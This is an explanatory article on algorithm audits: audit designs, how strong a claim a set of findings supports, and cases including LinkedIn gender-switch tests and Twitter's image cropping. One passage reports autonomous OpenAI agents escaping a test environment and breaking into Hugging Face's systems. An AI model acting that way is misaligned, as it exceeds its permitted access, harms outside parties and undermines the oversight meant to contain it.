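# From Individual to Collective Algorithm Audits: How Separate Findings Become Evidence About a System

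## What are individual and collective audits?

An algorithm audit tests an automated system's behavior to find out whether the system causes harm or breaks a standard. The auditor usually works from outside, comparing the system's inputs with its outputs. The system may rank search results, set credit limits, screen job applicants or answer questions in a chat window. The auditor may be a regulator, a university laboratory, a newspaper or a user who has noticed a problem.

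Algorithm audits adapt the "audit study", a method that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés, some under the name Emily and others under Lakisha, and compared how the employers treated them. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the same method to internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them.

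Definitions of an algorithm audit vary. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition in which the auditor queries a system repeatedly and draws conclusions about its workings and effects from the output. In *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an audit must also compare a product's performance with clearly stated expectations. A definition in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, also requires that the assessor be independent and that the audit aim at accountability. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses the broadest of these definitions, which covers anything people do, formally or informally, to test whether a system operates in a socially harmful way. It calls this everyday auditing when users do it in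 the course of ordinary use.

The loose sense of "audit" is more useful here because so much of the evidence starts with people who had no plan to audit anything. But calling something an audit in this sense does not indicate how strong the evidence is.

An individual audit is a test or documented complaint by one person, based on what the system did in that person's case. The technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson made one when he noticed that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. A collective audit combines and compares many people's tests, reports or records about the same system. For example, in September 2020 Twitter users began to suspect that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted test pictures, and other users replied with evidence for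 and against this.

Many audits are neither individual nor collective. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, was casually searching Google when she came across an advertisement linking her name with an arrest record. At that point, she had an individual audit. She then compared the advertisements that appeared for names associated with Black people and with white people, and found more arrest-record ads for the Black-associated names. This comparison was an expert's study and needed no other users.

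### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues sorted audits into five designs:

- In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program itself and examines it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, the researcher asks users what they did and what the platform showed them, or has them share their records, and leaves the platform alone.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests and stores the answers.
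- In a sock puppet audit, scripts pose as users, often through false accounts whose traits the researcher chooses.
- In a crowdsourced audit, real people take the place of the scripts, for pay or as volunteers, and hand over what they see.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading a system's code would reveal much. No programmer writes an explicit instruction to discriminate by race, and what a system does often depends on its data as much as on its code. A noninvasive user audit captures what happens to real people, but it has trouble identifying causes. If poorer users get worse search results, several things could explain it, since nobody deliberately varied anything. People also misremember and misreport what they did online. Scraping makes causes hard to identify too.

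Sock puppets and human testers do better on this point because the researcher can randomly assign traits to testers, as the résumé studies did with names. Sandvig and colleagues considered the crowdsourced design the most promising, partly because they thought in 2014 that using a script to pose as a user was risky under US computer-crime law, while paying a person to do the same job probably wasn't. Both designs are still standard. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, describes them as the main ways to study how a platform responds to its users.

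A researcher is in charge in all five types of audit, so everyday auditing fits the list poorly. This is one reason Shen and colleagues gave it its own name.

### Who runs the audit

In a first-party audit, the operator (the organisation that runs the system) audits itself. In-house auditors have the best access to the system, but their employer seldom publishes what they find. Outsiders with no contract with the operator carry out what Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, call third-party audits. For example, journalists at ProPublica analysed a score that predicts reoffending and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white ones.

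The term "second-party auditor" has two meanings. Costanza-Chock and colleagues use it for a contractor that the operator hires. Raji and colleagues use it for the other party to a contract, typically a customer, or someone the customer hires. ISO's international standard, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), likewise classes a company's audit of its own supplier as a second-party audit. A hospital that checks the AI note-taking product it has bought is a second party in the second sense, even though the maker doesn't pay it.

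The labels also don't show who paid for an audit. The hiring-software company pymetrics funded a study of its own product, several of its employees were co-authors, and the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit" until researchers objected in an open letter. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), most third-party algorithmic audits today are done by organisations paid by the company they audit. It is safer to state directly whether the operator, its contractors, its customers or outsiders did the work.

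Even auditors from outside the operator may work under conditions the operator sets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

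Users can test a system on their own initiative without anyone's permission, and Li and colleagues class these audits as a new kind of third-party audit. But operators can also recruit the public, as Twitter did after the controversy over its image cropping, when it released its code and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate bias in it. So who runs an audit is a separate question from how many people's findings go into it.

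### Crowds and collectives

Shen and colleagues also distinguish a crowd from a collective. Members of a crowd work independently on small tasks set by someone else, often without knowing where the investigation is going, while members of a collective help decide what to investigate. YouTube creators worked as a collective when they suspected that the site was stripping advertising income from LGBTQ+ videos. Without anyone assigning them tasks, they tried new examples, checked one another's results and argued about how the system might work.

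An audit involving many people is not necessarily collective in this sense. Many users of the travel site Booking.com noticed that its hotel ratings did not match their expectations, but they had few ways to talk to each other there, so Shen and colleagues rate that audit as less collective. Other cases are mixed. For example, a group of artists and researchers built ImageNet Roulette, a website that labeled photographs of people, and visitors then chose their own pictures and compared the results on social media.

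Who sets the question affects what an audit can find. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning system, and learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A crowd working through that team's task list would presumably have missed the same problem. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which presents a tool for communities to evaluate language models, gives the general reason for letting participants decide what to examine: people affected by a system often know what a harm looks like and which cases matter. Discussion among participants also helps. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, had 23 people look for harmful behaviour on their own, then invited them to interpret some of the findings in groups, and judged the group discussion invaluable.

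One advantage of a crowd is that a thousand testers can run the same search on the same day and a researcher can compare the results, whereas people following their own hunches run different tests. Both arrangements count here as collective audits if somebody combines the findings, so the term is broader than Shen and colleagues' "collective".

### Five claims of rising strength

Individuals suffer the harm, but the law and most accepted notions of fairness concern how a system treats people in aggregate. As a result, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, people may not know whether they have been wronged until they can compare their experience with other people's. How much they can then claim depends on what they have to compare it with.

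Take an invented case. Joan, an upholsterer who once took two years off work to nurse her father, applies to a bank for a loan. She meets every condition on the bank's website, and the bank's software turns her down within a minute. Joan, or somebody acting for her, might make any of these claims:

1. It happened once. The software rejected Joan although she met the published conditions.
2. It happens to others. The software has also rejected other applicants who met them.
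3. It happens at a certain rate. The software rejects 6 per cent of the applicants who meet them.
4. It happens more to one group. The software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.
5. A named feature of the system causes it. The software marks applicants down for a gap in their employment history, and for that reason it rejects more women.

To support the claim that it happened once, Joan needs a record of her application as she sent it, the refusal, and the date. She also needs the conditions the bank was publishing at the time, because plenty of refusals are correct and she can't show that hers was wrong without a standard to compare it with. Hansson could make his comparison within his own household. Even a well-documented refusal may come from a mistyped figure or a temporary fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues,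 2025) notes that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system.

Joan can make the next claim if she finds further cases that are comparable and independent. The other applicants must have met the same conditions and dealt with the same software, and each case must come from a different person rather than being one story retold. Suppose Joan describes her refusal on a forum and nine strangers send her their own, similar refusal letters. A fault peculiar to her application would no longer explain much. But she still wouldn't know how common the problem is, because the ten refusals could be out of 12 applications or 20,000.

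Calculating the rate of wrongful rejections requires the number of all qualified applicants. If the bank dealt with 20,000 of them, the ten letters prove a rate of at least one in 2,000. They can't show how high the rate might be, because other people whom the software wrongly rejected may never have told anyone. A random sample avoids this problem. If a regulator drew 500 qualified applications at random from the bank's files and found 30 refusals, the estimated rate would be 6 per cent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

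Comparing groups takes a rate for each of them, and enough cases in each for the difference to stand out from chance. Suppose the sample holds 200 women, 20 of them refused, and 300 men, 10 of them refused. The rates are 10 per cent and 3.3 per cent. Dai, Gradu and colleagues express such a disparity as a relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate in the whole population concerned:

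relative risk for women = 10% ÷ 6% ≈ 1.7

Qualified women are therefore wrongly refused about 1.7 times as often as the average qualified applicant and three times as often as qualified men, so it matters which comparison a campaigner quotes. With a sample this size, the true gap between women and men could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percentage points.

Joan's own refusal is almost no evidence for this claim, however well documented it is. A gap between groups is a difference between two averages, and Goyal and colleagues note that nobody can estimate it from a single query. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, with gaps of varying size, and had a second program estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating program was reasonably large.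 Access to the classifiers' internal workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were toy systems with artificial data, but the result is encouraging for outsiders, who can collect more cases far more easily than they can get access to the inside of a bank's software.

Testing the claim about a cause requires a comparison in which only one thing changes. The women in the sample may have asked for larger loans than the men, or had shorter credit histories. The disparity would then be real, but Joan's explanation would be wrong. An auditor could submit applications that are identical except for a two-year gap in employment, inserted at random into half of them. If the software rejects more of the applications with the gap, the gap is a cause of rejection. To support the words "for that reason it rejects more women", the auditor must also show that gaps are more common among the women who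 apply than among the men, and that the difference in rejection rates between men and women shrinks or disappears among applicants without a gap.

Each claim asserts more than the one before it, but auditors don't have to gather the evidence in that order. The researcher Benjamin Edelman tested Google by trial and error and found that searches on health topics always returned the company's own Google Health first. He inferred a hard-coded rule of a kind that Google had publicly said it would never use. He had good evidence about a mechanism without surveying users. Similarly, matched applications could prove that the bank's software penalises employment gaps without showing how many real applicants have been denied a loan because of the penalty.

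## What can one person's test show about a system?

One well-documented case proves that a system can behave in a certain way, which is enough to refute a claim that it never does. Suppose the bank that turned Joan down had promised to approve everyone who met its published conditions. Her documented refusal would prove the promise false, even if the bank could show thousands of correct approvals.

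A single test shows little about how often the software goes wrong. Suppose an inspector draws one qualified application at random from the bank's files and finds that the software rejected it. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty in such a result as a 95 per cent confidence interval, which excludes the true rates that would have made the result too unlikely, allowing 2.5 per cent at each end. If the software wrongly rejected 1 per cent of qualified applicants, a single draw would turn up a rejection only 1 per cent of the time, so the inspector can exclude that rate and every other rate below 2.5 per cent. She can't exclude any high rate, because software that rejected everybody would always produce this result. The interval therefore runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

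A clean result is weak too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that n clean tries leave open, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten tries without an error rule out only error rates above 26 per cent (the shortcut is slightly off for so few tries), a hundred rule out rates above 3 per cent, and 300 rule out rates above 1 per cent. So a bank manager who tries ten applications and sees nothing wrong hasn't answered Joan. If the software wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified applicants, ten tries will show no errors more than half the time.

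Both calculations assume that somebody chose the tries before knowing how they would turn out, which is rarely how complaints start. A person who asks a chatbot one question a day for a year, and then posts the single absurd answer, has seen one failure in 365 tries, which gives an interval of about 0.007 to 1.5 per cent. Readers of the post see only the failure and don't know how many questions the person asked.

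### The LinkedIn gender tests

Joan's refusal is wrong on its face because it contradicts the bank's own conditions. No single output of a social media feed is wrong in that way, because no published standard sets how many people should see a post. If 800 people see one, its author can only compare that number with another, as dozens of women did in 2025 on LinkedIn, the professional networking site.

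The trend goes back to June of that year, when the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men, Matt Lawton and Stephen McGinnis, to publish the same post at the same time as them. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, according to Rosseinsky's *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*. Gallop's post reached about 800 people, while each of the men got several thousand impressions (displays of the post), according to Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*.

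The experiment's organisers wanted to find out "who could say what", Evans (2025) wrote that November in a petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*. Many people took it as a test of gender bias, but she wrote that it "wasn't designed to test gender", since the organisers thought they had enough data on that already. By her account, the post contained every word that the Trump administration had banned from the NSA's website, along with others such as "goddess" and "feminist", so the result concerns a very unusual post.

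Evans gave each author's reach as a share of their followers: 0.6 per cent for Gallop, 8 per cent for herself, 143 per cent for Lawton and 51 per cent for McGinnis. She concluded that the test had exposed "proxy bias", in which neutral-looking signals put certain people at a disadvantage. Four posts are too few to support that conclusion. If the order were random, the two men, Lawton and McGinnis, would still take the top two places one time in six. Gender also can't explain the gap between the two women, which was wider than the gap between Evans and McGinnis (13-fold compared with sixfold).

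Follower count is a poor denominator here as well. Lawton's figure was 143 per cent, so people who didn't follow him must have seen the post, and the number of followers isn't the number of people who could have seen it. The measure also gives small accounts a higher percentage for the same reach. A reach of 5,000 people equals half of a following of 10,000, but less than 4 per cent of Gallop's 140,000.

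That autumn Megan Cornish, a mental health communications strategist, set her gender to male for a week. Telford reports that her impressions quadrupled, while Rosseinsky gives a rise of 399 per cent, which would be almost fivefold. But Cornish had also asked ChatGPT to make her writing more "male coded". It removed words like "communicator" from her profile, added phrases about "driving ethical growth", and rewrote some of her old posts in the same style.

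This is confounding, where two or more possible causes change together and nobody can separate their effects afterwards. The gender setting may have caused the whole fourfold rise, or the new wording may have, or neither. Culture Plus Consulting varied the wording and kept the gender setting the same. Masculine-coded posts reached 1,402 and neutral ones 1,186, with feminine-coded posts lowest. This suggests that language has an effect, but the 18 per cent gap between masculine-coded and neutral posts is much smaller than the fourfold rise.

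Another problem is that Cornish chose old posts that had done badly. A bad result is usually partly bad luck, and the luck is unlikely to be as bad the second time, so such posts tend to improve whatever the author changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects the whole wave of tests, since people mostly tried the switch after months of disappointing numbers.

It is also unclear what result would have counted against the theory. Cornish's write-up of the experiment drew fewer impressions than she had got used to as a "man", which puzzled her until she realised that she had written it in her own voice. That may be the reason, but on this reading both high and low numbers support the theory.

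Other women then ran their own tests. *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) and *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (Sifted, 2025) collected several of these tests, which had little in common beyond the general idea.

| Tester | What she changed | For how long | What she reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
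| Lucy Ferguson | Name | 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | One week | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting only | Two weeks | Impressions up 914% | Sifted |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | About three months | Impressions more than doubled | Rosseinsky |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender setting, name and photo | 48 hours | Reach up | Rosseinsky |
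| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting | About two weeks | 30,717 impressions for content that had earlier got fewer than 150 | Telford |
| Cass Cooper | Apparent gender and race | A day or more | Reach down | Telford |

Taylor, Ranger and Ayling ran the cleanest tests, because each changed only one thing. Ayling also forgot about the switch within a day, so she can't have started writing differently because of it. She still called her test "in no way scientific", and she was right that it had no control, so nobody knows how her numbers would have changed over those three months if she had left the setting alone.

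Cooper, who is Black, suspected that the white women posting their successes had overlooked race. Her reach fell when she changed her own profile, though accounts of the change differ. Hinchliffe and Rosseinsky describe a profile that read as a Black man's, while Telford writes that Cooper first presented herself as a white man and did even worse as a Black man. Yvonne Jackson, who founded an AI company, wrote that some women lose reach when they switch gender, and that her own reach rose when she removed her ethnicity.

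But Kamales Lardi, a consultant who describes herself as a person of colour, reported a rise of 421 per cent after following Cornish's approach, according to Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn see engagement spike after switching profiles to ‘male’*. Race may well change the effect, but these cases are too few and too different to tell.

Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found both women and men whose visibility barely changed. Sifted found that some men who switched to "female" reported a drop, while others reported little or no difference.

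### What LinkedIn denied

LinkedIn replied on 20 November 2025 with *Putting members first*, a post by Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI. As Social Media Today quotes it, Jain wrote that the company's systems "do not use demographic information", such as age, race or gender, to decide how visible a post is. She said staff had examined some of the members' comparisons and concluded that the posts' distribution "was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information". She added that a difference in reach "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias". A spokesperson told Rosseinsky that the company regularly checks for gender disparities across millions of posts, but none of these statements came with figures.

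If the denial is accurate, something other than the gender setting caused the rises that Taylor, Ranger and Ayling saw. But women's posts still might not reach as many people as men's. Jain listed position, industry, network and activity among the signals that LinkedIn does use, and men and women differ in all of these on average. The wording of a post also matters. Carol Kulik, a professor at the University of South Australia, accepted that LinkedIn didn't intend to suppress anyone. But when asked whether the algorithm was responding to gendered language, she told Telford, "Of course it is!"

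LinkedIn researcher Guillaume Saint-Jacques made much the same point when he told Fortune (2020) that identical treatment can still leave people with unequal results. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which Jain co-wrote, sets out a policy with separate parts for equal treatment by the AI and equity in the product as a whole. The women's suspicion of unequal reach and the company's statement about its inputs could therefore both be correct.

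Another possible cause is that readers may respond more warmly to a post under a man's name and photograph, and the algorithm then shows the popular post to more people. Social Media Today raises this possibility but notes that it doesn't fit well with the results of testers who changed only a setting in their personal demographic information, which other members don't see. For those testers, the possible causes are a hidden effect of the setting, which LinkedIn denies, and ordinary variation in how many people see a post.

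### How much reach varies anyway

One person's weekly impressions can vary widely. Peter Walker, who runs the data team at the finance-software company Carta, checked his own numbers because so many people he knew believed that LinkedIn was secretly suppressing them. In *You Are Probably Not Being Shadow Banned on LinkedIn*, Walker (2025) reported that by 19 May his weekly impressions had fallen more than 60 per cent from the week before six times that year, or nearly one week in three. Somebody who loses 60 per cent of their impressions, changes their gender setting and then returns to their normal level will record a rise of 150 per cent, even if the setting had no effect.

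Single posts vary more. In *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird*, Walker (2025) wrote in July that two of his posts in a row got 28,873 and 181,026 impressions, and that the one with fewer impressions drew more reactions and comments. In a test like Ferguson's, which compares one day with a week, one lucky post can determine the day's result. This variation also makes Maron's result less persuasive. Her repost did more than 200 times better than the original. If the setting generally had an effect on that scale, most of the women who tried it would have seen an enormous jump, but many saw none.

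One reason for the variation is that LinkedIn assembles a different feed for each member. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues explain in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* that, to suggest posts from outside a member's network, the company's software picks 2,000 candidates that suit that member's interests. A post's reach is therefore the sum of many separate decisions, which depend on who the author's contacts are, what they have clicked on before and which other posts they could be shown at the time. Gallop and Lawton published identical words at the same moment, which ruled out the time of day as an explanation, but their audiences were still different.

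The system may also have changed while people were testing it. LinkedIn's vice-president of engineering wrote in August 2025 that the company had recently put large language models into the systems behind the feed. A later change may have happened during the gender tests. RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts* cites a paper from February 2026, revised that May, in which LinkedIn's engineers wrote that a new ranking model had been handling most feed traffic for over three months. If the February version already contained that sentence, the new model was in place by mid-November 2025, and anyone who compared a week in October with one in late November was comparing two systems. PPC Land reports that LinkedIn described a rebuilt feed in March 2026, so even a perfect test from 2025 would need to be repeated.

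RecurPost also quotes a warning from LinkedIn's help pages that members' impression counts "are estimates and may not be precise". This is a minor problem compared with the others, but the testers had no other source of numbers.

### Which results people hear about

Suppose that a member's reach doubles by chance in one week out of 20, and that 200 women each change their gender setting for a week, with no effect on their reach. About 10 of the women will see their reach double anyway, and any number from about 4 to 16 would be unremarkable.

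Suppose 200 women try the switch on LinkedIn, and ten see a doubling that the switch didn't cause. All ten post about it, but only ten of the other 190 do, because they have less to report. A reader who counts the 20 posts will conclude that the switch works for half of the women who try it, when only one in 20 saw a doubling. More testers wouldn't help, because 2,000 women with the same posting habits would produce about 100 posts that report a doubling and 100 that don't.

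Nobody knows how many people took part in the real tests, or how many of them kept quiet, so nobody can correct for this. With a full list of attempts, a reader could check whether there were more big rises than chance would produce. The attempts that people chose to describe can't show this, because success stories would fill the feed whether or not the system was biased.

Retelling can make one person's test more misleading. The Job Insiders' *What happens when women pretend to be men on LinkedIn?* (2026) cites the Washington Post, Telford's newspaper, for the story of a woman whose impressions quadrupled with the "same content, same network, same posting behavior". But Telford had described how ChatGPT reworded Cornish's material. Although the retelling mentions "slightly more 'masculine-coded' language" a few lines later, a reader who remembers only the first description will think that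 only her gender changed.

### An audit of a different part of LinkedIn

A week before Jain's post, outside researchers published a systematic audit of LinkedIn that did find a gender gap. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) studied the tool recruiters use to find candidates. They ran 78 searches, many of them on five consecutive days, and collected the rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred each candidate's gender from the first name. When two of the researchers checked 5,700 profiles by hand, 95 per cent of the labels agreed.

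Unlike the feed tests, the audit had a denominator, because for narrow searches the researchers could collect practically the whole list of matching candidates. If women make up 40 per cent of that list, a ranking that treats the sexes evenly should have about ten women in its first 25 places. LinkedIn had published this standard in 2019, along with a correction that reorders the results to meet it. The company reported that, after the correction, the worse-off group held on average about 99 per cent of its expected share of the first 100 places.

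Behzad and colleagues found a significantly larger shortfall in the 12 searches for which they had nearly complete lists, with women the worse-off group. The gap was widest in the first 25 results and had mostly closed by the hundredth. Very short lists can't match every proportion (three places can't be 40 per cent female), but a gap remained at the top after the researchers allowed for that. Over the following days, women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 and the first 50 places.

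The study is limited by its use of a cheaper version of the tool, which shows only people within three steps of the account holder's network. The researchers also wrote the searches themselves, so real recruiters' searches may give different results.

None of this settles the argument about the feed, because either component could be biased while the other is fair. Talent Search ranks people for a recruiter by how well they fit the job and how likely they are to reply, while the feed ranks posts for a reader. The 2019 correction also sorts candidates by gender to balance the results, whereas Jain wrote that the feed does not use gender.

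### A design that would have tested the claim

Ayling thought the women's results were "enough evidence of a pattern" to deserve investigation, and they are a good reason to investigate. They don't yet amount to a collective audit, because the tests differed too much for anyone to combine the results. They ran for different lengths of time (a day for Ferguson, three months for Ayling), changed different things (Cornish's vocabulary, a single setting for Ranger), and used different measures (impressions in one case, people reached in another).

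The same women could have run a test that answered the question. Suppose 200 of them sign up before any of them has results. Each writes her posts in advance, on her usual subjects and without mentioning the experiment, and schedules equal numbers for two separate weeks. A coin toss decides in which week her gender is set to "male", and she changes nothing else. Walker noticed that posts can take off as late as the fourth day, so everyone counts each post's impressions over its first ten days and leaves a gap between the test weeks. Everyone reports her totals for both weeks, whatever they show.

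This design deals with most of the earlier problems. In any week, about half of the women are listed as men, so a software update or a busy news day affects both conditions alike. Each woman is compared with herself, so differences between the women's audiences don't distort the comparison. Advance sign-up provides the missing denominator, the number of women who took part. Because a coin toss decides which week comes first, no one can choose to switch when her numbers are low.

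The analyst then divides each woman's reach in her "male" week by her reach in the other week and averages the 200 ratios, using logarithms so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. If reach doubles by chance in one week out of twenty, as in the earlier example, the average is accurate to within about 6 per cent. The same 200 people who could produce ten misleading success stories could therefore also detect a bias of 10 per cent, provided that all of them reported. If every account's reach varied as much as Walker's, the margin of error would be about 30 per cent, and a fourfold effect would still be easy to detect.

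One group could change only their names and photographs, and another only their wording, to find out whether readers or language make the difference. Researchers would struggle to do this without volunteers like the women, who already had real accounts and followers. When Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles for controlled experiments on Talent Search, LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

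Even this experiment would measure only what happens when a woman changes her setting, name or style. It would not show whether women's ordinary posts reach fewer people than comparable posts by men. Finding that out would require a sample of existing posts from the whole feed, which LinkedIn is far better placed to draw than its members are.

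## How do separate complaints become a shared investigation?

The women who tested LinkedIn could read about each other's results but couldn't repeat them, since each had her own audience and only she could see her numbers. Twitter's image cropping was much easier to investigate together. Every reader of a tweet could see how the algorithm had cropped the picture, and anyone who doubted an explanation could post a new picture to test it.

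Shen and colleagues used this case and others to work out how everyday audits develop. They collected 15 examples, studied four of them closely, and described four stages:

1. Initiation: one or more users notice something wrong, usually while doing something else.
2. Awareness raising: they tell other people.
3. Hypothesising and testing: people propose explanations and try them out.
4. Remediation: the operator, a court, the press or the users themselves respond to the problem.

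An audit can skip stages, return to an earlier one or stop at any point. Shen and colleagues called their scheme a set of "untested assumptions". They started with famous cases and found the rest by searching news and social media, so the scheme may not fit complaints that nobody took up.

### The Twitter cropping tests

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, was discussing on Twitter how the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a wide screenshot of the two of them side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again. The preview still showed him, so the algorithm wasn't simply choosing one side.

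Other users then changed the test. One made a very long picture with Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a large blank space between them, so the preview could fit only one face. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the algorithm might be selecting for red, because McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one. With the ties swapped, the preview still showed McConnell. Many people copied the layout and varied the background, the contrast and the number of people. Some tried cartoon characters or dogs.

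Some of the most useful contributions were objections. Li and colleagues quote a user who thought the algorithm was responding to the contrast between facial features and skin. Another said the two politicians' faces also differ in other ways, such as a smile or glasses, and proposed darkening McConnell's face, lightening Obama's, and comparing each edited photo with the original. This is a better test than swapping ties because only the skin tone changes. A third user wrote a program to post a series of pictures, each with a Black man, a blank panel and a white man.

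The early tests ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for what happened with two particular photographs. Like the LinkedIn results, the tests were self-selected, so they couldn't show how often the algorithm preferred white faces in general.

Twitter first replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had "more analysis to do" (Texas Public Radio, 2020). By 21 September, the Guardian was reporting that Twitter had apologised. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), a blog post of 1 October, describes the cropping system, which predicted where people would look first, and the company's test of it. Staff combined two faces in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face the system rated as more eye-catching. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white with Black, white with Indian,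 white with Asian, and male with female.

With 200 trials the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the company could easily have missed a preference of 55 to 45, and a later statistical analysis did find disparities. In the post, Twitter maintained that it had found no bias, but it accepted that automatic cropping could cause harm, said it should have published its test earlier, and promised users more control over previews. Users had therefore won a promise of change before anyone had measured the size of the problem. In May 2021 Twitter dropped the algorithm and began showing standard-shaped pictures in full, a change that Social Media Today attributed to the company's work on bias.

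### Three audits that went differently

The same algorithm had drawn a complaint in January 2019. The news site VentureBeat tweeted a photograph of two women and two men, and the preview cut off only the women's heads. A handful of people replied, mostly to argue about whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues don't know why the two cases went so differently. The people who started them had similarly large followings. The racial test may have drawn more people because it gave them something to copy and vary, which the gender complaint did not. The Black Lives Matter movement may also have made people more alert to racial bias by September 2020.

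In about 2011, small business owners began to compare their experiences on the forum of the review site Yelp. Many said that the site's filter hid their good reviews after they turned down a sales call about advertising. Others on the forum suggested that the filter was removing reviewers who looked fake, such as those with no profile picture and few friends. Owners examined which reviews had disappeared, and reviewers posted new ones to see whether they would stay visible.

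To separate the two explanations, someone would have had to compare advertisers with non-advertisers whose reviewers looked equally genuine. The owners sued without success, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence. They also mention almost 700 lawsuits, but one source they cite for this is an article about "nearly 700 FTC complaints", so the figure probably refers to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

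The Booking.com users had a much stronger case. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question expected a score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Anyone could check this by filling in the form, and a researcher later confirmed it in a formal audit. But the guests could warn one another only in the text of their hotel reviews, and the problem got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves, probably as an indirect result of the audit. The Yelp owners, who had a forum and whose livelihoods were at stake, drew far more attention even though their claim was unproven.

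### Five roles in 17,984 tweets

To find out what all the participants in such an audit do, Li and colleagues compared four cases on Twitter: the image cropping, ImageNet Roulette, the Apple Card and Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as 18th-century European paintings and often made people of colour look white. A keyword search produced 33,597 tweets. They sorted 1,200 by hand to train a program that discarded irrelevant tweets, leaving 17,984. They then assigned 1,800 tweets to five roles and trained a second program to label the rest, with 88 per cent accuracy.

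| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: suggests a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection: gives an example for or against | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification: spreads news or brings in other people | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation: adds social, technical or cultural background | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
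| Escalation: reacts with anger, shock or humour | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Total tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| Participants who tweeted only once | 94% | 86% | 90% | 87% |

In the cropping case, about 10,000 people took part in an investigation that nobody organised, and fewer than 600 of them tweeted more than once. Even so, about 1,700 tweets offered hypotheses or evidence.

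The other three cases involved much less discussion. Their conversations, counting a tweet and all its replies, averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 tweets, compared with almost 13 in the cropping case. Most people posted their own result or a link, and few replied to anyone. The idea that users build on one another's tests therefore fits the cropping case much better than the other three.

The people who posted most were rarely the ones whose tweets got the most likes and retweets. In each case other than cropping, only one account was in the top ten for both. In the cropping case, seven of the ten accounts that posted most belonged to people with a technical or research background, and eight of the ten with the most likes and retweets had more than 1,000 followers.

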